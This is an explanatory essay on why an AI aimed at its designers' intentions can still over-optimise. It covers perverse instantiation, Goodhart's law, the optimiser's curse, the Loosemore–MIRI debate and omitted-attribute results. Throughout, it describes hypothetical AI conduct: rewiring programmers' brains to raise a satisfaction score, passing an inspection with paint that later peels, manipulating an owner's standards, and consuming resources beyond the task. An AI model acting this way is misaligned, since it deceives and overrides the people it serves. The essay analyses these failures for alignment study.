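# Why an AI told to do what its designers intended can still pursue that target too hard

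## Targets that point at the designers' intentions, and what pursuing them too hard means

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as people want. A central choice is the alignment target, which is what developers build or train an AI to aim at. Developers can write the target out as a goal or a set of rules. They can also point the AI at a person or a process, so that it aims at whatever its designers meant or whatever people would want after thinking longer. Proposals that point at people's intentions grew out of problems with written goals.

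*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes engineers who give a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, the task of finding a process that removes cancerous cells from a human body without harming the patient. The goal protects the patient, but it leaves the system free to steal resources, spread robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere and kidnap people for experiments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation, in which the AI does what its makers asked, but in a way that they did not foresee and that does great damage. One of his examples, as summarised in *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to his book, is an AI with the goal of making people smile, which acts directly on their facial muscles or brain chemistry.

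Soares traces these cases to the way optimisation treats whatever a goal leaves out, rather than to bad luck with wording, and illustrates this with a 2001 suggestion by Bill Hibbard. Hibbard proposed training a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then having a powerful AI take the actions that would produce the most of it. Each possible outcome can be described by the number of human-shaped objects that look happy, their average size and their average moral worth. In ordinary life almost all such objects are people roughly two metres tall, who matter morally, so a count of happy faces looks like a fair guide to a good world. But Hibbard's goal includes only the count. The highest counts go with very small objects, and the smallest things that can mimic a smile have little moral worth, so the best plan by this goal is to manufacture tiny animatronic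 figures in enormous numbers. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the general point that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, optimisation will often push the others to extreme values.

A designer's first impulse is to patch the goal, requiring real humans if the AI would build animatronics, then forbidding drugs if it would drug the humans. Soares objects that each patch rules out one method while the AI goes on maximising the same count, so it turns to the closest method still allowed, such as stimulating the pleasure centres of the brain. He compares the problem to image recognition, where nobody can write a rule by hand for spotting a cat in a video, but engineers can train a system to do it. Perhaps they could likewise build a system that learns what to value.

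### From instructions to extrapolated wishes

Bostrom calls this kind of delegation indirect normativity, which means setting an AI's values by reference to a process or a set of people instead of listing the values. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he proposes it because people may not know what they truly want or what is in their interest. He argues that a superintelligence would probably judge most questions better than its makers, so they should hand over some of the work of choosing values as well as realising them. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), a commentary on the book, lists the approach with three other ways of giving an AI acceptable motives: specifying them directly, keeping the AI's ambitions small, and starting from a system whose motives are already good and making it more intelligent.

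An intention target is any alignment target whose definition refers to what the designers or operators meant. In the narrowest version, the AI carries out instructions literally. King Midas's wish that everything he touched turn to gold was granted this way. An AI that follows expressed intentions works out what the speaker meant, which takes considerable knowledge of language, culture and institutions. This would have saved Midas, but people can also mean things that are ill-informed or cruel.

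Some researchers therefore want the AI to follow what people prefer rather than what they mean. An AI can observe revealed preferences, the ones a person's behaviour displays. But behaviour also reflects addiction and ignorance, and the same behaviour can be optimal for many different sets of goals. Informed preferences are those a person would have if she were rational and knew the facts. They leave out many of her mistakes, but an AI can't find them by observation alone, because someone has to supply the corrections. An AI could go further and promote a person's objective interests (what is good for her) or moral values (what is right). It would then no longer take its direction from what anybody meant, although designers may want such standards as limits on an AI that targets their intentions.

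Intention targets also differ in how much the AI must know about its user. LessWrong, a forum and reference site on rationality and AI, describes a hierarchy under the heading Do What I Mean (DWIM), which means using a model of the user's wishes and beliefs to choose plans the user would accept. At the lowest level the AI has no such model, so a user who tells it to cure cancer may have to veto plans that remove the cancer and kill the patient. One level up, the AI has a general notion of what people care about, including health, and its surgical plan includes sealing the blood vessels that the operation cuts. At the next level it also models what the user believes, and can tell the user when it expects a result that they do not.

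"Do What I Know I Mean" requires a psychological model that predicts the user's preferences. An AI at this level could infer that the user wants the cancer gone because she wants the patient to be well. An AI at the "Do What I Don't Know I Mean" level also notices when a fact the user lacks might change her mind. LessWrong recommends that the AI then warn the user rather than act on its own prediction, unless people trust the model a great deal. The highest level is extrapolated volition, which is what a person or group would want if they knew more and reasoned better.

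The higher levels save the user work but add risks. A full model of someone's wishes is a very complicated target, harder to train and easier to break than a single task. LessWrong also describes a "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", in which the AI is right so often that the user stops checking its plans, even though it is right only 99% of the time and the stakes require 99.999999%.

Soares sketches how engineers might build such a system. The AI has a model of the world, and the designers mark one part of it as the model of the operator. They add rules for extracting the operator's preferences from that part, and a mechanism that raises or lowers the AI's rating of each outcome to match those preferences. He thinks this might be enough for a concrete request, such as curing cancer and then awaiting instructions. It may not be enough when the operators do not know what they intend, as with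 a request to do what they would want if they had more knowledge and more time to think.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed a target for that harder case in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which set out what he took a "Friendly" AI's objective to be. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains "volition" with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and he asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is A and his volition is B, and a friend who knows where the diamond is would not help him by handing over A. An AI following Yudkowsky's proposal would make the same correction for everyone. It would predict what people would ask for if they "knew more, thought faster" and were closer to being who they would like to be, and LessWrong adds that it would keep the desires on which people converge. Where people would still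 disagree after that reflection, their volition is not "coherent" and gives the AI no common direction.

Supporters of the idea have attached strong cautions to it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, reserves it for an extremely advanced AI and for developers who are extremely confident that they can align it on complicated targets. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) counts it among the candidates for a first-best solution but warns that it may be very difficult to implement. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the researcher Paul Christiano (2012) tried to write an indirect goal down precisely. He described the result as the first exact specification he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it an adequate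 solution to the control problem.

### What people value, what designers define and what the AI estimates

Christiano's caution is about the gap between what people want and what a designer manages to define. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Curse* describes that gap using V for what people truly value, T for the target the designers defined for the AI, and U for the AI's current estimate of T.

Suppose a programmer joins a firm that pays by the line of code, as IBM once did, according to LessWrong. The managers want useful software (V), but the contract pays by the line (T). The programmer hasn't read the contract and guesses that the firm pays for finished features (U). Given a job that takes 200 clean lines or 1,000 padded ones, he writes the 200. After he reads the contract, his guess matches T exactly, and he writes the 1,000.

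Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people optimise for it. Its usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The newcomer's story also shows why better understanding need not help. The amount by which the AI overrates an outcome has two parts:

U − V = (U − T) + (T − V)

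The first part shrinks as the AI learns, because evidence about the world brings its estimate closer to the target. Learning doesn't change the second part, which the designers set when they defined T.

An intention target sets T to "whatever V turns out to be", but this does not guarantee that T equals V, because designers still have to define that phrase. They must decide which people count and at what moment, whether the AI should read their wishes from their actions or from their brains, and what to do when those wishes conflict. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post about learning human goals from data, argues that none of these is a fact an AI could discover. People have to specify the answers or a way of finding them, and they can get either wrong. An intention target may still make T − V much smaller than a hand-written goal would.

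### Two senses of "too hard"

Over-optimisation means searching so hard for a high score on a target that the result gets worse by the standard the target stood for. The term covers two failures, which an example from LessWrong's *Mild optimization* helps to tell apart.

A user asks an AI to paint one car pink. The designers set T at 1 if at least one car is pink and at 0 otherwise. This looks safe, because a second pink car earns nothing. The AI cannot be certain how its plans will turn out, however, so it ranks them by expected score. If p is the probability that a plan yields a pink car, the expected score is

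1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p

A plan with a probability of 0.9999 therefore ranks above one with 0.999. Once the car is pink, the AI can still inspect the paint, post a guard at the garage or paint a spare car. Each step may raise the probability slightly, and T doesn't penalize any of them. According to LessWrong, if every plan has a slightly better alternative that takes a little more energy, that is enough for the AI to use up all the energy it can reach. Bostrom calls this outcome infrastructure profusion, and EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* lists it separately from perverse instantiation. Here the AI understands correctly what a pink car is, but it does far more than the task requires.

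Now suppose the designers replace the 0-or-1 rule with an intention target. The AI is to leave the car as its owner meant it to be, and T measures this by whether she would say yes on seeing it. The AI compares a great many plans. Most of them involve a tin of paint. A few score higher for reasons that the designers would call mistakes: a pink film that looks flawless at the inspection and peels off a week later, or a conversation that lowers the owner's standards before she looks. Neither plan takes much energy, and the AI may be finished within the hour. It has pursued the target too hard in the sense that its search has found places where the definition of the intention is wrong. LessWrong stresses that this takes no malice. An AI that looks only for high values of U will tend to land where U has come apart from V, and more so the more options it considers. (One reason is the optimiser's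 curse: the option with the highest estimated value is, on average, one whose value was overestimated.)

These are arguably a single failure. If T matched V in every respect, an AI could pursue it to the limit without harm, since V already accounts for everything the AI would use up. On this view, the guard on the garage and the peeling film both expose errors in the definition. The distinction is still useful when designers look for a remedy. A cap on energy would stop the AI from fortifying the garage but not from using the film. A better account of what the owner means by a pink car would rule out the film but would not specify when the AI should stop guarding the garage. Mild optimisation, which means pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping, has to deal with both problems, and an instruction to optimise mildly is another definition that may contain errors for the AI to find.

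A human painter doesn't need to be told when to stop. She paints the car and goes home because she takes the request to include some idea of how much trouble the job is worth. An AI at the level of "Do What I Know I Mean" would also have that idea in its model of the car's owner.

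## The view that an AI which understands the intention will know when to stop

If an AI's model of the car's owner already includes how much trouble the paint job is worth to her, a separate instruction to stop looks unnecessary. The argument has four steps:

1. People who give an AI a task intend a limited result, reached at a sensible cost and without side effects they would object to.
2. The AI aims at what they intend.
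3. A plan that overshoots this result, or spends more on it than they think it is worth, is a worse way of doing what they intend, so the AI ranks it lower.
4. The AI therefore stops where they would want it to stop.

Suppose the owner values having a pink car at $500. A guard on the garage raises the probability that she has one from 0.999 to 0.9999, which is worth 0.0009 × $500, or 45 cents, to her, but he charges $200 a night. An AI that scores plans only by the probability of a pink car hires him, while an AI that weighs everything the owner cares about does not. The second AI can look for the best plan without being told to try less hard, because the best plan by her standards is a modest one.

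The argument is valid if the target inside the AI is V, what the owner truly values. Critics mostly attack the second step, arguing that an AI may know what people intend without aiming at it, or may aim at a faulty definition of it. They can also question the first step, since people often have no intention about situations they have never thought of.

### Why a superintelligence should not need telling

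Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, defended the view against some well-known disaster scenarios. His title comes from Gary Marcus's remark in the *New Yorker* that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. In a similar scenario from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Soares's paper, a superintelligence rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore sees a "glaring inconsistency" in an AI that is too clever for anyone to stop, yet believes that benevolence might involve forcing people into something violently against their will. If a person proposed the jars, he writes, most of us would question that person's sanity.

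Loosemore blames a picture of AI as a logic engine that treats its conclusions as final, which he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He argues that any capable system would know that its abstract concepts have blurred edges, that its probabilities contain errors and that it has to cut its searches short. The scenario works only if the nanny answers "I don't care" when its programmers tell it that its reasoning has gone wrong and that the drip plan proves it. Loosemore thinks no coherent system that understood its own fallibility so well would behave that way. He expects such an AI to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take in as much context as possible, much as human minds settle on an answer by satisfying many weak constraints at once. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a forum version of the paper, makes the slightly weaker claim that the redesign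 would make the AI "less unstable, and (probably) safer".

Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, restates Loosemore's point as an argument about testing. During development, programmers ask the AI to put a red block on a green one, to turn off the lights, and to say whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of a sonnet. Each request requires some understanding of what the programmer means. An AI that ignored context enough to read "make people happy" as "put them on drips" would also write a sonnet when asked to move a block, so it would fail its tests long before it became dangerous. This version is more convincing than Loosemore's own because it doesn't rely on a prediction about how a flawed AI would redesign itself.

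The computer scientist Ernest Davis reached a similar view by a different argument. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) argues that understanding ethics as people now understand it is "one of the easier problems facing AI", whereas Bostrom treats ethics as extremely hard to put into a machine. Bostrom credits a superintelligence with great powers of social manipulation, and Davis points out that a manipulator with no grasp of what people consider moral would be at a serious disadvantage. Davis infers that the AI must already have learned human morality, and he finds it hard to see what technical difficulty remains in getting the AI to follow it.

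Davis suggests that the designers name a collection of admirable people, now dead, whose biographies the AI has read, and tell it not to do anything that these people would mostly have seriously disapproved of. They have to be dead because Bostrom would otherwise predict that the AI will manipulate their preferences. The rule would forbid what the AI does in one of Bostrom's own examples, where it makes exactly one million paperclips as instructed and then exhausts the resources of the universe checking its count. Davis offers the rule only as a minimum standard, enough to keep the AI from exterminating or enslaving anyone. He doesn't want the AI to look for a better morality than ours, since it might decide that humans are vermin, and he would feel safer with an AI guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700.

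### Knowing what people want without wanting it

Soares answers this kind of argument with the example of contraception. Natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but people who learn this do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. They go on wanting what they wanted before. Similarly, an AI could work out what its designers meant without coming to want it. Soares concludes that designers must build an AI to pursue their intentions as well as understand them.

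The example also weakens the contradiction that Loosemore describes. A couple who use contraception aren't mistaken about evolution. Similarly, the nanny could accept that its beliefs are fallible and that its programmers made a mistake when they wrote its goal, and still rank the drip first, because the ranking doesn't depend on a false belief about what they meant. Loosemore treats a conflict with the designers' intentions as evidence of bad reasoning, but this is true only if the AI's goal is already to do what they intend.

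Davis's argument has the same gap, as his own example shows. A master manipulator understands its victims' morality very well but uses that knowledge for other purposes.

Testing during development would catch an AI that misunderstands people, but an AI that understands them and is indifferent might pass. Sotala once spoke with someone "very high on the psychopathy spectrum" who had been socially successful, even charismatic, despite believing until a rather late age that crying was a social strategy people adopted to win sympathy. He also suspects that many people behave decently only because society rewards and punishes them, and that an AI might learn to give the right answers for as long as others can hold it to account. Still, he defends only a "weak difficulty thesis", that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts, and he expects that capable and cautious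 researchers could probably solve the problem.

In a 2013 essay built around the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care, Rob Bensinger of MIRI rejected the idea that designers could tell an AI to adopt their intentions as its goal once it is intelligent enough to grasp them. The order to change goals is itself code that the programmers have to write before the AI understands them, so they must define what it is supposed to change into. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, quotes the essay's claim that the programmers' "imperfect understanding remains the causal basis" of the AI's actions long after it has come to understand their values fully.

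### Faulty definitions and missing intentions

Barnett points out that Bensinger's genie isn't disobedient. It cares a great deal about the goal its programmers gave it, but not about what they meant by it. The problem is the definition, T.

An exchange about "checking code", the part of the program that compares the AI's goals with what the programmers said they intended, shows how much depends on the definition. Yudkowsky thought checking code was an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore found this odd and asked why an AI that is supposed to check with the programmers before it acts would rewire their brains before asking them.

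Loosemore and Yudkowsky seem to have different programs in mind. In Loosemore's, the AI must check every plan with the programmers before acting, including a plan to rewire them, which they would refuse. In Yudkowsky's, the check is a quantity for the AI to raise, and brain surgery on the programmers is one way to raise it. An AI that understood its programmers perfectly would follow whichever version they had installed. Designers who build Loosemore's check and give it priority over everything else also supply much of the motive that Soares asks for, but they still have to define what counts as asking and as a free answer.

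The rule about admirable dead people is also a definition. Someone has to choose the people, and the AI has to judge what "mostly" and "seriously" mean and reconstruct the people's opinions from biographies. Davis can reply that his rule only has to exclude extermination and slavery, and that almost any reading of it would. That is a fair defense of the rule as a minimum standard, but it helps less with deciding when to stop, because an AI can go too far in many ways that Abraham Lincoln would not have seriously disapproved of.

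Even an AI that reads people's minds perfectly may find no intention about a situation they never imagined. Sotala mentions that the invention of the aeroplane forced societies to redefine land ownership. A legislator who had never imagined flight had no view on how far above a field its owner's rights extend, and later generations had to settle the question by balancing private and public interests.

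Some gaps in an intention are much easier to fill than the legislator's. Soares describes an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), who used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeatedly varying and selecting them, to develop an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the printed tracks on its own motherboard into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The engineers had not thought about radio, but they had presumably wanted a circuit that would work on its own, so their intention extends to this case fairly easily.

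An AI may also fill a gap differently from the way people would. Sotala reports a suggestion that people's views about animals might change faster if people did not eat meat. An AI might start from human values but soon count a cow's life as equal to a person's because it doesn't eat. It could ask its operators instead, but it would first have to recognise which gaps matter to them. Soares imagines a system that spends a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about differences in elevation. The programmers have lost interest by the time it asks whether happy people need to have brains. Asking also could not settle the matter if the operators do not know what they intend.

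### What language models changed

Loosemore and Davis were arguing about hypothetical machines, but by 2023 people could use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI that usually did what they meant. Barnett argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He read MIRI's older writings as describing two difficult tasks: specifying a function that tells good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person does, and getting an AI to pursue the outcomes that function rates as good. GPT-4, he argued, had brought the first task within reach, because anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and read the answer. Knowledge inside a system that might lie or stay silent would not be usable in the same way. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had expected AIs never to understand them.

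Barnett's main evidence is a 2017 talk by Soares. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps pouring until the room floods. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at such a task.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He thought the hard part was getting the right thing into its preferences. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings, but they were never the obstacle to building it. He also added a preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an older essay that critics had cited against him. In it he wrote that the essay was about how complex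 human values are, and so how much an AI's preferences would have to contain, not about what AIs can understand.

Another commenter thought this missed the disagreement, because everyone had assumed a superintelligence would understand people and the surprise was how early that understanding came. Statements by Yudkowsky and Bensinger support the commenter. Barnett notes that in 2010 Yudkowsky praised the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so soon.

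Forum readers were still arguing about this in late 2025, focusing on Bostrom's book. Some thought that language models had refuted him. Others objected that he had explicitly allowed for an AI that understands what its makers meant but isn't motivated by it. The critics, however, were thinking of the moment when the programmers set the goal. In a passage that Davis quotes, Bostrom says that the definition of moral terms "must bottom out in the AI's programming language", which suggests that the programmers would have no machine to consult that already understood the concepts. Bostrom can be right that understanding doesn't guarantee good motives and still have been too pessimistic about the tools designers would have.

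It is less clear how much this early understanding helps. One of Yudkowsky's allies remarked in the same thread that a program could also phone a stranger and ask what is good, and that nobody thinks this solves any part of alignment. The comparison seems unfair, since a stranger would be slow and wouldn't know the context, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. Another commenter gave a concrete use, which is that developers can make a system reason in written text that people can read.

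The evidence on whether models care about what people want is harder to interpret. One participant who sympathised with MIRI's position thought that current language models do care about people's preferences, but was unsure whether powerful AIs would do so robustly, with no competing goals, in new situations, and under much greater optimisation pressure. One sign of progress would be models that resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around their restrictions) without additional filters. Conversations with GPT-4 could not establish such robustness. Tests in which agents know what their users intended but can score higher by ignoring it provide more direct evidence.

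Language models have therefore removed one part of the original worry, because designers no longer need to write out human concepts by hand. The broom that floods the room because it doesn't know what its master wants is a poor model of a system trained on human language. But this does not show that a system will use its understanding to limit what it does. Language models also can't supply an intention where people have none, although they can help people notice the gap and decide what they want. And if developers use a model's answers as the goal for another AI, those answers become a T with its own errors.

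Those errors may matter less in some designs than in others. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that we should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely, rather than AIs with long-term aims of their own. The most important requirement for such a system is that it rejects options for going rogue, and the essay claims that this leaves much more room for error than giving an AI our values to pursue. This is probably the most defensible form of the view that understanding will keep an AI within bounds, because it no longer requires T to match V everywhere. The AI must still recognise rogue options, including ones unlike anything its designers had in mind.

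## The view that hard search finds the errors in any definition of the intention

Yudkowsky, Soares and others expect errors in the target to matter a great deal, even if the AI understands its designers perfectly and sincerely pursues the target they gave it. People have to define "what we meant" before they have seen every situation the definition must cover, so some bad plans will score higher than they should. A wider search is more likely to find those plans.

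Suppose that one plan in a million benefits from an error large enough to put it at the top of the ranking. An AI that draws a thousand plans at random has about a 0.1% chance of meeting such a plan. For an AI that draws ten million, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

The same definition can pass every test with a weak system and fail with a stronger one. Real systems rarely draw plans at random. Many improve a plan in small steps, each in whatever direction raises the score, and this method exploits errors in the score as readily as it makes real improvements.

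### The optimiser's curse

Noisy estimates can cause part of this effect even when the definition is correct. In an auction where every bidder makes an honest guess at what an item is worth, the winner is usually someone who guessed too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the same thing happens to anyone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate.

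Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let V be the true value of an option and U its estimate, and suppose that each estimate is right on average. Call the option with the highest estimate "chosen" and the option with the highest true value "best". Then

U(chosen) − V(chosen) ≥ U(chosen) − V(best) ≥ U(best) − V(best)

The first step holds because no option is truly worth more than the best one, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than the chosen one. The last expression averages zero because the best option's estimate is unbiased, like all the others. The first expression must therefore average zero or more, so the chosen option can't beat its estimate on average and will usually fall short of it.

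The chosen option falls further short of its estimate, on average, as the number of options grows. If all the options are worth the same and the errors are independent and normally distributed, Smith and Winkler put the average disappointment at 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. It reaches about 3.2 with a thousand options and 4.9 with a million, so for errors of this kind even a very large search adds only moderate overestimation.

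The disappointment also shrinks when the options' true values differ. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time, compared with 33% when they are equal. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected the sizes of the disappointment in this example, but the pattern stayed the same. Errors that the options share also do less harm, because an AI that overrates every plan by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

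The problem is much worse when the AI estimates some options far less accurately than others. Yudkowsky named the combination of the optimiser's curse and Goodhart's law "Goodhart's Curse". LessWrong's account of it gives an example with ten actions. Five are truly worth 10 each, and the AI's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are truly worth −20 each, and the estimates of those have a standard deviation of 100.

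The highest of the five good estimates is typically about 12.3. For a bad action to beat it, its estimate must be at least 32.3 above its true value, which is only 0.323 standard deviations. Each bad estimate stays below that level with probability 0.627, so the chance that all five do is

0.627^5 ≈ 0.097

The AI therefore picks a bad action about nine times in ten. When it does, the action's estimated value averages about 108, although its true value is −20. The AI gets about −17 per decision on average, but would get −5 by picking at random.

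Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, in which the decision maker moves each estimate towards a prior expectation, and moves noisier estimates further. In this example the true values average −5 with a standard deviation of 15. An AI that knows this and knows how noisy its estimates are will keep about 98% of the distance between a good action's estimate and −5, but only about 2% for a bad action, whose estimate is much noisier. A bad action's estimate of 108 falls to −2.5 and a good action's estimate of 12.3 falls only to 12.0, so the AI chooses the good action.

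So the AI can correct for the curse if it knows how unreliable each estimate is. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. If the AI wrongly believed that all ten estimates had a standard deviation of 2, it would correct 108 only to about 106 and still choose the bad action. Another point, made on LessWrong, is that a wide enough search would also find mistakes in the prior and in the estimates of noise.

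### The error that learning leaves in place

Even a perfect correction removes only the AI's errors about its target (U − T), not the designers' errors in defining it (T − V), so learning more can make the result worse. Suppose an AI has to choose between an honest paint job, with T and V both at 10, and a trick with T at 30 but V at −20. At first, the AI's estimates of T have independent errors with a standard deviation of 40. These errors lead it to choose the honest job 36% of the time and the trick 64% of the time, for an average true value of about −9. After careful study, the standard deviation falls to 1, and the AI picks the trick practically every time, for an average of about −20.

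Making the target our best estimate of what we intended moves the error from the definition of a good paint job to the definition of "intended". Suppose the designers define what a person intends as the set of wishes that best predicts her behaviour. The car's owner has bought cigarettes every week for twenty years, though she has always wanted to quit. An AI using this definition would paint her car the right shade of pink and also buy her a carton of cigarettes. If the designers rely on what she says instead, they must specify which statements count and what to do when she contradicts herself.

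This regress shows that the error is unlikely to be exactly zero, but not that it stays large, since each round of correction may shrink it. The argument also holds only if the remaining errors do serious harm under strong search.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives one example of search finding an error in a learned definition of the intention. The AI learns a reward function from a human's comparisons between steps. The human judges each step partly by where it leads, but a standard learning method treats the comparisons as if they showed only what the human wants for its own sake, so the learned reward mixes means with ends. In the paper's example, the policy that scores best by this learned reward earns a true reward of −1, and even a slight confusion of means with ends can produce such a result. Similarly, an AI working for the owner of the car might notice that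 she was pleased to see the painter buy paint, conclude that she wanted paint, and fill her garage with it. The paper's theorem concerns a single constructed case and doesn't show how often the failure would occur, but an AI that learns intentions from approval could easily make this mistake.

### Four ways a target comes apart from what people meant

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that optimisation breaks the link between a measure and a goal. For example, a town might ask an AI to redesign its park the way residents meant in a public consultation. The AI calculates a score, T, for each design from survey ratings, letters and written comments. V is how well the park would give residents what they really want.

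| Mechanism | One-line model | What happens with the park |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | T = V + random noise | The winning design owes part of its score to a lucky survey sample |
| Extremal | V = T + x up to a threshold, and V = T + y beyond it | The scoring rule worked for ordinary parks, and the AI proposes one unlike any of them |
| Causal | V normally raises T, but the AI sets T directly | Contented residents write thank-you letters, so the AI arranges for people to write letters |
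| Adversarial | T = V + X, and someone else makes X high where it suits them | A property developer floods the consultation with comments |

The regressional effect is the optimiser's curse again. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it the most fundamental of the four effects because any inexact measure produces it, but it is also the mildest. If noise is the only problem, the town should still build the highest-scoring design and expect to like it a little less than the score suggests.

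Extremal failures can have two causes. The AI may have learned too simple a rule, for example by fitting a straight line to data on parks from a range where the true curve was nearly straight. Or the relationship may change beyond some point. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. In either case, the AI's rule may fit perfectly until its search goes outside the range of the data.

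The shape of the set of feasible plans can also produce an extremal failure by itself. Suppose T and V are positively correlated across possible plans, but only plans with T² + V² ≤ 25 are feasible. A modest search for high T will find plans that score well on both. An exhaustive search will end at T = 5, where V must be 0.

Causal failures don't require any misunderstanding. The AI may know that letters don't make anybody happy. Counting grateful letters would be a sensible way to choose between existing parks, and the measure fails only when the AI acts on the letters themselves. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an engineer who uses a map of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, even though enough windmills in one place will slow the wind.

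The adversarial case involves other agents with their own goals. It includes the "cobra effect", named after a story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Designers who train an AI by rewarding it for a high T are in a similar position to those authorities. The AI might also change what people say they meant, which combines the adversarial mechanism with the causal one.

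### When the damage is severe

According to LessWrong's account of Goodhart's Curse, the exact conditions for it "have not yet been written out in a convincing way". The account includes a counterexample to any claim that strong optimisation of an imperfect measure always ends badly. If T and V are positively correlated and jointly normal, with no boundary like the circle above, the plan with the highest T is the best choice for anyone who can observe only T, and its V will probably be very high.

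LessWrong also notes an asymmetry in the example of happy faces. An AI that made real people as happy as possible would produce more smiles than there are now, though perhaps only one for every 10^30 that an AI that made microscopic faces could produce. The best worlds by V therefore score well above average on T, even though the best worlds by T are worthless by V. This asymmetry may contain a general condition for the curse, but LessWrong doesn't claim to have found it.

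Later researchers worked out a simpler case, in which T = V + X and the error X is independent of V. They represented stronger optimisation as a higher threshold for T and calculated the average V among the plans that pass it. That average depends on how quickly very large errors become rarer as their size increases.

The normal distribution is light-tailed, which means that extreme values become rare very quickly. Fewer than 1% of values that are four standard deviations above the mean are also five above it. If V and X are both standard normal, a total of 8 is about nine million times as likely to come from 4 + 4 as from 0 + 8. A plan with a very high T therefore tends to have a high V as well, and the average of V rises in proportion to T:

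E[V | T = t] = t × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

when both have a mean of zero. Noisier errors reduce the slope but never turn it negative. More generally, if X has lighter tails than an exponential distribution and V has no upper limit, V grows without limit as the threshold rises.

With heavy tails, a value that is already huge is almost as likely to be a little larger. Suppose the densities of V and X are both proportional to exp(−√|x|). A total of 100 is then about 63 times as likely to come from 0 + 100 as from 50 + 50, so nearly all of a high score comes from either V or X alone. If X has sufficiently heavier tails than V, it comes from X, and as the threshold rises, the average of V falls back to what it was before any selection.

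The researchers called this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". A reader objected that ending up where you started is not a catastrophe. The researchers answered that for a superintelligence the starting point might be disastrous, if an average plan means putting the world irreversibly into some random state. But they agreed that if the errors are independent, selection can never push V below its starting average.

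The weakest part of this analysis is its assumption that errors are independent noise added to each plan's quality. A reviewer's ratings of AI-written proposals may be a good guide to ordinary ones but useless for a proposal that contains expert psychological manipulation. Such errors occur in particular kinds of plan, which a strong search is more likely to reach.

Even a small departure from independence can change the answer. Suppose V is standard normal, and the AI makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 on plans whose V lies between −1 and 1, and no errors on other plans. This AI is more accurate than one that makes such errors on every plan. But almost every plan with a very high score is a mediocre plan the AI has overrated, and the average V of those plans cannot rise much above 1 however high the threshold. The light-tailed result is encouraging, but it would be unwise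 to rely on it for plans chosen by a capable system.

### Targets that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a case in which search can make things worse than they were at the start. A person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited. A robot's target includes only some of these attributes and increases with each one it includes.

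Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its target, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

One of their examples is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four amounts, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

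Suppose the platform starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 18, and that no attribute can fall below zero. At first the system makes things better, because the platform has too little revenue and engagement. The total reaches 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero, which brings the total down to 14.1. The target is the same throughout, and the system keeps trading diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement after those trades have begun to lower the total.

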